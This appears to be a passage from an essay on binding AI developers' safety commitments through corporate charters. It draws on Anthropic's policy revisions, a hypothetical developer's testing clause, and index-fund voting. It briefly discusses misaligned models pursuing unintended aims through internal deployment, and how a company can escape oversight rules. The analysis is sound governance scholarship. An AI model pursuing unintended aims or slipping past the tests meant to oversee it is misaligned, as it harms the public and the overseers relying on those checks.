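In Johnson and colleagues' data, takeover defences stopped helping companies about five years after an IPO, but companies hardly ever removed them. Safety rules seem to become outdated faster. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were, in its words, "essentially chat interfaces". According to Anthropic's change log, the first revision came thirteen months later. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and released four more versions by 8 July. Its policy page still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

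Many of the changes corrected rules that had turned out badly:

- **A margin nobody could measure.** The 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for models that grow between tests. A year later Anthropic said its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.
- **A deadline that made tests worse.** Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and said the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the interval from three months to six.
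- **Studies slower than the models.** Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

If the 2023 text had been in a charter, a shareholder could have sued over those three days.

Targets can also expire because they have been met. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to build a method by January 2027 that would find holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October and retired the goal.

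The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been especially hard to define and apply. In early February 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It soon replaced that threshold with one based on doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents from November. On the 9th, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On the 10th, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction, but a judge enforcing a charter clause would still have to choose between them.

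This is good evidence against putting thresholds and test methods into a charter. It is weaker evidence against Wrenfield's clause, which specifies who must examine a model and leaves the choice of tests open. Anthropic has recently moved in one direction on who does the checking. Its April 2026 version let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This suggests that rules about who checks a model go out of date more slowly than rules about what to measure.

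Safety commitments can still go out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that certain kinds of misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through customers' use. Wrenfield's clause takes effect only at release, so Wrenfield could comply with it and still run an untested model on its own computers for a year.

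### The pressure to weaken a rule when it starts to cost something

The same change log contains the best evidence for making commitments binding. Anthropic's policy required a standard of protection against theft once models became dangerous enough. On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders in general. The earlier text had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called the revision minor, and in the same month it put that level of safeguards into effect for the first time.

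A company often learns what a rule requires only when it has to comply, so a change to the rule at that point could equally be an honest correction or a convenient one. Outsiders cannot tell which it was, and the people who made the change may not be able to either, which is a reason to require someone else's agreement.

The pressure will probably grow. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share-sale filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Its policy treats this same ability as a danger threshold. A board that has told investors the business depends on that ability will find it hard to judge a delay impartially.

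But binding has limits, because a company that cannot repeal a rule may make it easy to satisfy instead. Anthropic says it could have done this rather than make the February 2026 rewrite, by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. That would have kept the rule in name but defeated its purpose. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but it also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

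On balance, the evidence more strongly supports binding a company to a procedure that delays it by weeks than binding it to a pause of unknown length. The company has less reason to escape the procedure, and a mistake in the procedure does less damage.

### The tester as a guardian

Fried and Reiter's objection to guardians mostly doesn't apply to Wrenfield's clause, which takes a little discretion away from the board, but a smaller version of it applies to the tester. If Wrenfield can replace a tester who finds problems, the next one will find fewer, but a slow or hostile tester whom nobody can replace could hold up every release. The clause limits the damage by letting the tester only report, not forbid anything, but it should also set a deadline for the report. Having an independent body approve testers, as Anthropic's trust approves reviewers, would help prevent Wrenfield from replacing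 a tester with one who finds fewer problems.

Like Hershey's trust, the foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk needs the company's profits for its own work, so Fried and Reiter expect little conflict between the foundation and investors. A shared interest in profits would not work for safety commitments, because a tester who earned more when the model sold well would be a worse tester.

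Fried and Reiter are not very worried about letting investors remove guardians. They expect investors to hold back when humanity is really at risk, because investors share the concern or because they fear public criticism and government action. They think investors are most likely to step in when directors behave unreasonably. By the same reasoning, Wrenfield's shareholders would not vote to weaken a test that matters. But this depends on shareholders being able to recognise the danger when they vote. When tests are as inconclusive as Anthropic's were on biological risk, investors can sincerely believe that a cautious director is being unreasonable.

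### Who agreed to be bound

A clause like Wrenfield's has a stronger claim to shareholder consent than most of the takeover defences, because it is in the charter before the public buys shares. Investors who dislike it can offer a lower price or not buy. Anthropic's public investors had the same choice, since the filing had set out the founders' votes.

AI could surprise Wrenfield's shareholders at least as badly as the poison pill surprised shareholders who had approved staggered boards, so a charter should allow for such surprises. Zeng writes in *Charter Amendment Rules* that a charter is not a "suicide pact" and that companies can amend it when circumstances change. The two-thirds vote and the expiry date both give Wrenfield a way out of the commitment.

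Shareholders' consent makes it fair for them to bear the cost of the rule, but it doesn't give them authority to accept a danger on behalf of everyone else. Under Wrenfield's clause, only shareholders vote on whether to weaken the protection. A supporter of the clause can answer that the board would decide if the clause didn't exist, and outsiders have no vote on the board either.

### Promises to people outside the contract

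In Johnson and colleagues' bonding theory, a supplier gains a customer by making a believable promise. The theory does not apply directly to the public, which gives an AI developer nothing in exchange for safety and has no order to cancel.

Some other people do rely on these promises. In the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, critics wrote that people had made career decisions because they believed Anthropic would pause. One recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding, and wrote "That's not how commitments work" about a promise that its maker can change at any time. Karnofsky answered that the complaints about broken promises probably had some truth to them, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what or who had relied on it. He also thought a new kind of policy was bound to change dramatically.

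That exchange supports a modest version of the bonding argument. A clause that is hard to weaken would help Wrenfield hire cautious researchers, who can leave. The public would also benefit, even though the promise is made to the researchers. How much depends on whether the researchers care about the same dangers as the public and would give up their shares in protest.

Enforcement has a similar gap. *Self-Binding Corporations* mentions Boeing, whose seven-page charter contains no policy responding to the accidents that have endangered its business. Boeing's shareholders have a financial reason to sue over safety, because airlines can buy from another manufacturer after a crash. In the Wrenfield example, most of the harm falls on strangers, so shareholders have less reason to sue. A shareholder with other motives might still ask a court to stop an untested release, and the case would be fairly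 simple because the court could check whether a test report exists.

### Rivals who take up the work

If a staggered board makes a company's managers lazy, a competitor's success does not undo the harm to that company's shareholders. But rivals' actions can cancel the benefit of a company's safety commitment, as Fried and Reiter argue about guardians.

A simple formula shows what this means for a developer that holds back:

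harm avoided = H − r × H′

If a developer stops work that has an expected harm of 10, and there is an 80 percent chance that a rival takes it up as a result, the effect depends on how careful the rival is. If the expected harm from the rival doing the work is also 10, stopping lowers the overall expected harm from 10 to 8. If the rival is more careless and that figure is 15, stopping raises the overall expected harm to 12. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise.

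This objection is serious against a promise to halt but much weaker against Wrenfield's clause. A few weeks of testing only delay a release, so a rival has little to take over. Fried and Reiter also warn that engineers may take a shelved project to another company, but few would leave over a short delay.

Restraint can also spread. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. This is evidence that rivals copy voluntary frameworks when these demand little, but not that they would copy a demanding one or make it hard to repeal. Karnofsky had earlier suggested giving early commitments an "escape clause" that releases a company when a developer without similar rules is close to building something more capable. The clause protects the company from being the only one to stop, but in a race it could apply most of the time.

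A law would bind every developer under the same government at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps, and writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

Index funds, which hold shares across the whole market, may want safety for the same financial reason that the diversified investor in Roe's account would object to pollution. In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) uses standard investment theory to argue that funds should support proposals that reduce "systematic" risk, the risk of a shock to the whole economy, even at some cost to a single company. Owning many companies protects investors against the failure of one, but not against a shock that affects them all.

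A fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company, including Wrenfield, would gain $15 million on its Wrenfield shares if Wrenfield skipped the test. If $3 billion of the $4.5 billion in expected harm to outsiders fell on other listed companies, the fund would lose $30 million on its shares in those companies, so it should vote to keep the clause. Weakening the clause requires two thirds of the votes, so such funds could block the change with just over one third.

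The argument matters for the clause because it suggests the vote would go to people with a reason to use it well. Gordon also answers the worry that funds which own competing companies will discourage competition. He argues that reducing a risk to the whole economy protects employees and consumers as well as shareholders. For AI, that answer holds only if the danger is real, because a joint slowdown over an imaginary risk would only reduce competition.

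Directors may not even be allowed to run a company for its diversified shareholders. Gordon (2023), replying to Kahan and Rock, points to *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien*, in which a parent company made its subsidiary pay out cash that the subsidiary could have used for exploration. Gordon asks why directors may accommodate a controlling shareholder in this way but not diversified ones.

Critics doubt that the funds will do much:

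- **They feel only part of the harm.** Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, makes this point about climate change. In the example, if only $1 billion of the harm falls on listed companies, the fund loses $10 million, gains $15 million and votes to skip the test, although everyone together is still $3 billion worse off.
- **Their managers have conflicts.** Tallarita adds that one manager runs dozens of funds with different interests. A technology fund would lose from a rule that a broad fund should support.
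- **Lower risk may not mean higher returns.** Fisch (2020) asks whether investors already receive compensation for bearing systematic risk. This has less force against a catastrophe, which lowers the average outcome as well as making it less certain.
- **Many companies have a controller.** Tallarita notes that most companies around the world are private or controlled. *Controlling Externalities* (2021) reports that index funds' environmental campaigns are concentrated in countries where companies usually have no controlling shareholder. It concludes that controllers typically have weak financial reasons to count harm to others, which makes government regulation more important.

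The last point is the most damaging, since founders or a foundation control the developers discussed here. UAO Research (2026) reports that the most popular AI governance proposal at Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026 won about 27 percent of the vote. That total presumably includes the founder's votes against, so support among other shareholders was higher, but the proposal still lost.

Index funds might not support Wrenfield's clause. Fisch lists annual elections and one vote per share among the things they favor, and shareholders passed every resolution against supermajority rules in the seasons that Bebchuk and colleagues studied. Those rules protected directors, so a fund could oppose them and support Wrenfield's clause without contradiction, but its voting guidelines may treat both the same way.

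### Votes, additions and expiry

The effect of the two-thirds vote depends on who owns the company. If Wrenfield has thousands of scattered shareholders, its directors would have to persuade a large majority in public, so they would find it hard to weaken the clause quietly just when it starts to matter. The vote would be a weaker check at Anthropic, where the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes on top of their special share. They already own at least a tenth of that class, so other shareholders could stop them only if roughly three quarters or more of the remaining Class A votes opposed the change. A separate vote of shareholders with no ties to the founders would be a stronger check.

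Someone also has to decide what counts as weakening. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its research threshold referred to the pace of progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. The company said neither of that month's two small edits significantly changed the policy, but a critic could call the narrower definition a weakening. If Wrenfield's board decides what counts, it can avoid the shareholder vote by calling a change a clarification. The clause should treat any change as weakening unless it only adds a requirement.

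A board that can add requirements can respond quickly to new dangers. When Wrenfield learns that internal use is riskier than release, its directors can require a test before internal use that same week. But they will hesitate to add a test if removing it, should it prove useless, takes the votes of two thirds of shareholders. It would be better to let the board withdraw its own additions and reserve the shareholder vote for the original text. Those additions would then be ordinary policy, as easy to drop as Anthropic's promise to pause.

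The expiry date is the main safeguard against rules that outlive their reasons, but five years may be too long. If each year brings a 20 percent chance that events make the rule wrong, the chance of error reaches 67 percent after five years, about the level at which even the slow amendment route stopped being worthwhile in the earlier numerical example. Expiry does solve a problem shareholders faced with old staggered boards. Directors could keep those boards by never proposing a change, whereas Wrenfield's clause expires if no one acts.

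That helps directors who dislike the clause. They can decline to propose renewal, or hold back a risky model until the day after the clause lapses. Wrenfield could reduce both problems by requiring the board to put renewal to a vote a year before expiry. The draft does not specify how many votes renewal needs. If a simple majority is enough, Anthropic's founders could decide renewal alone under a clause like this, as long as they still held their special share and most of them agreed.
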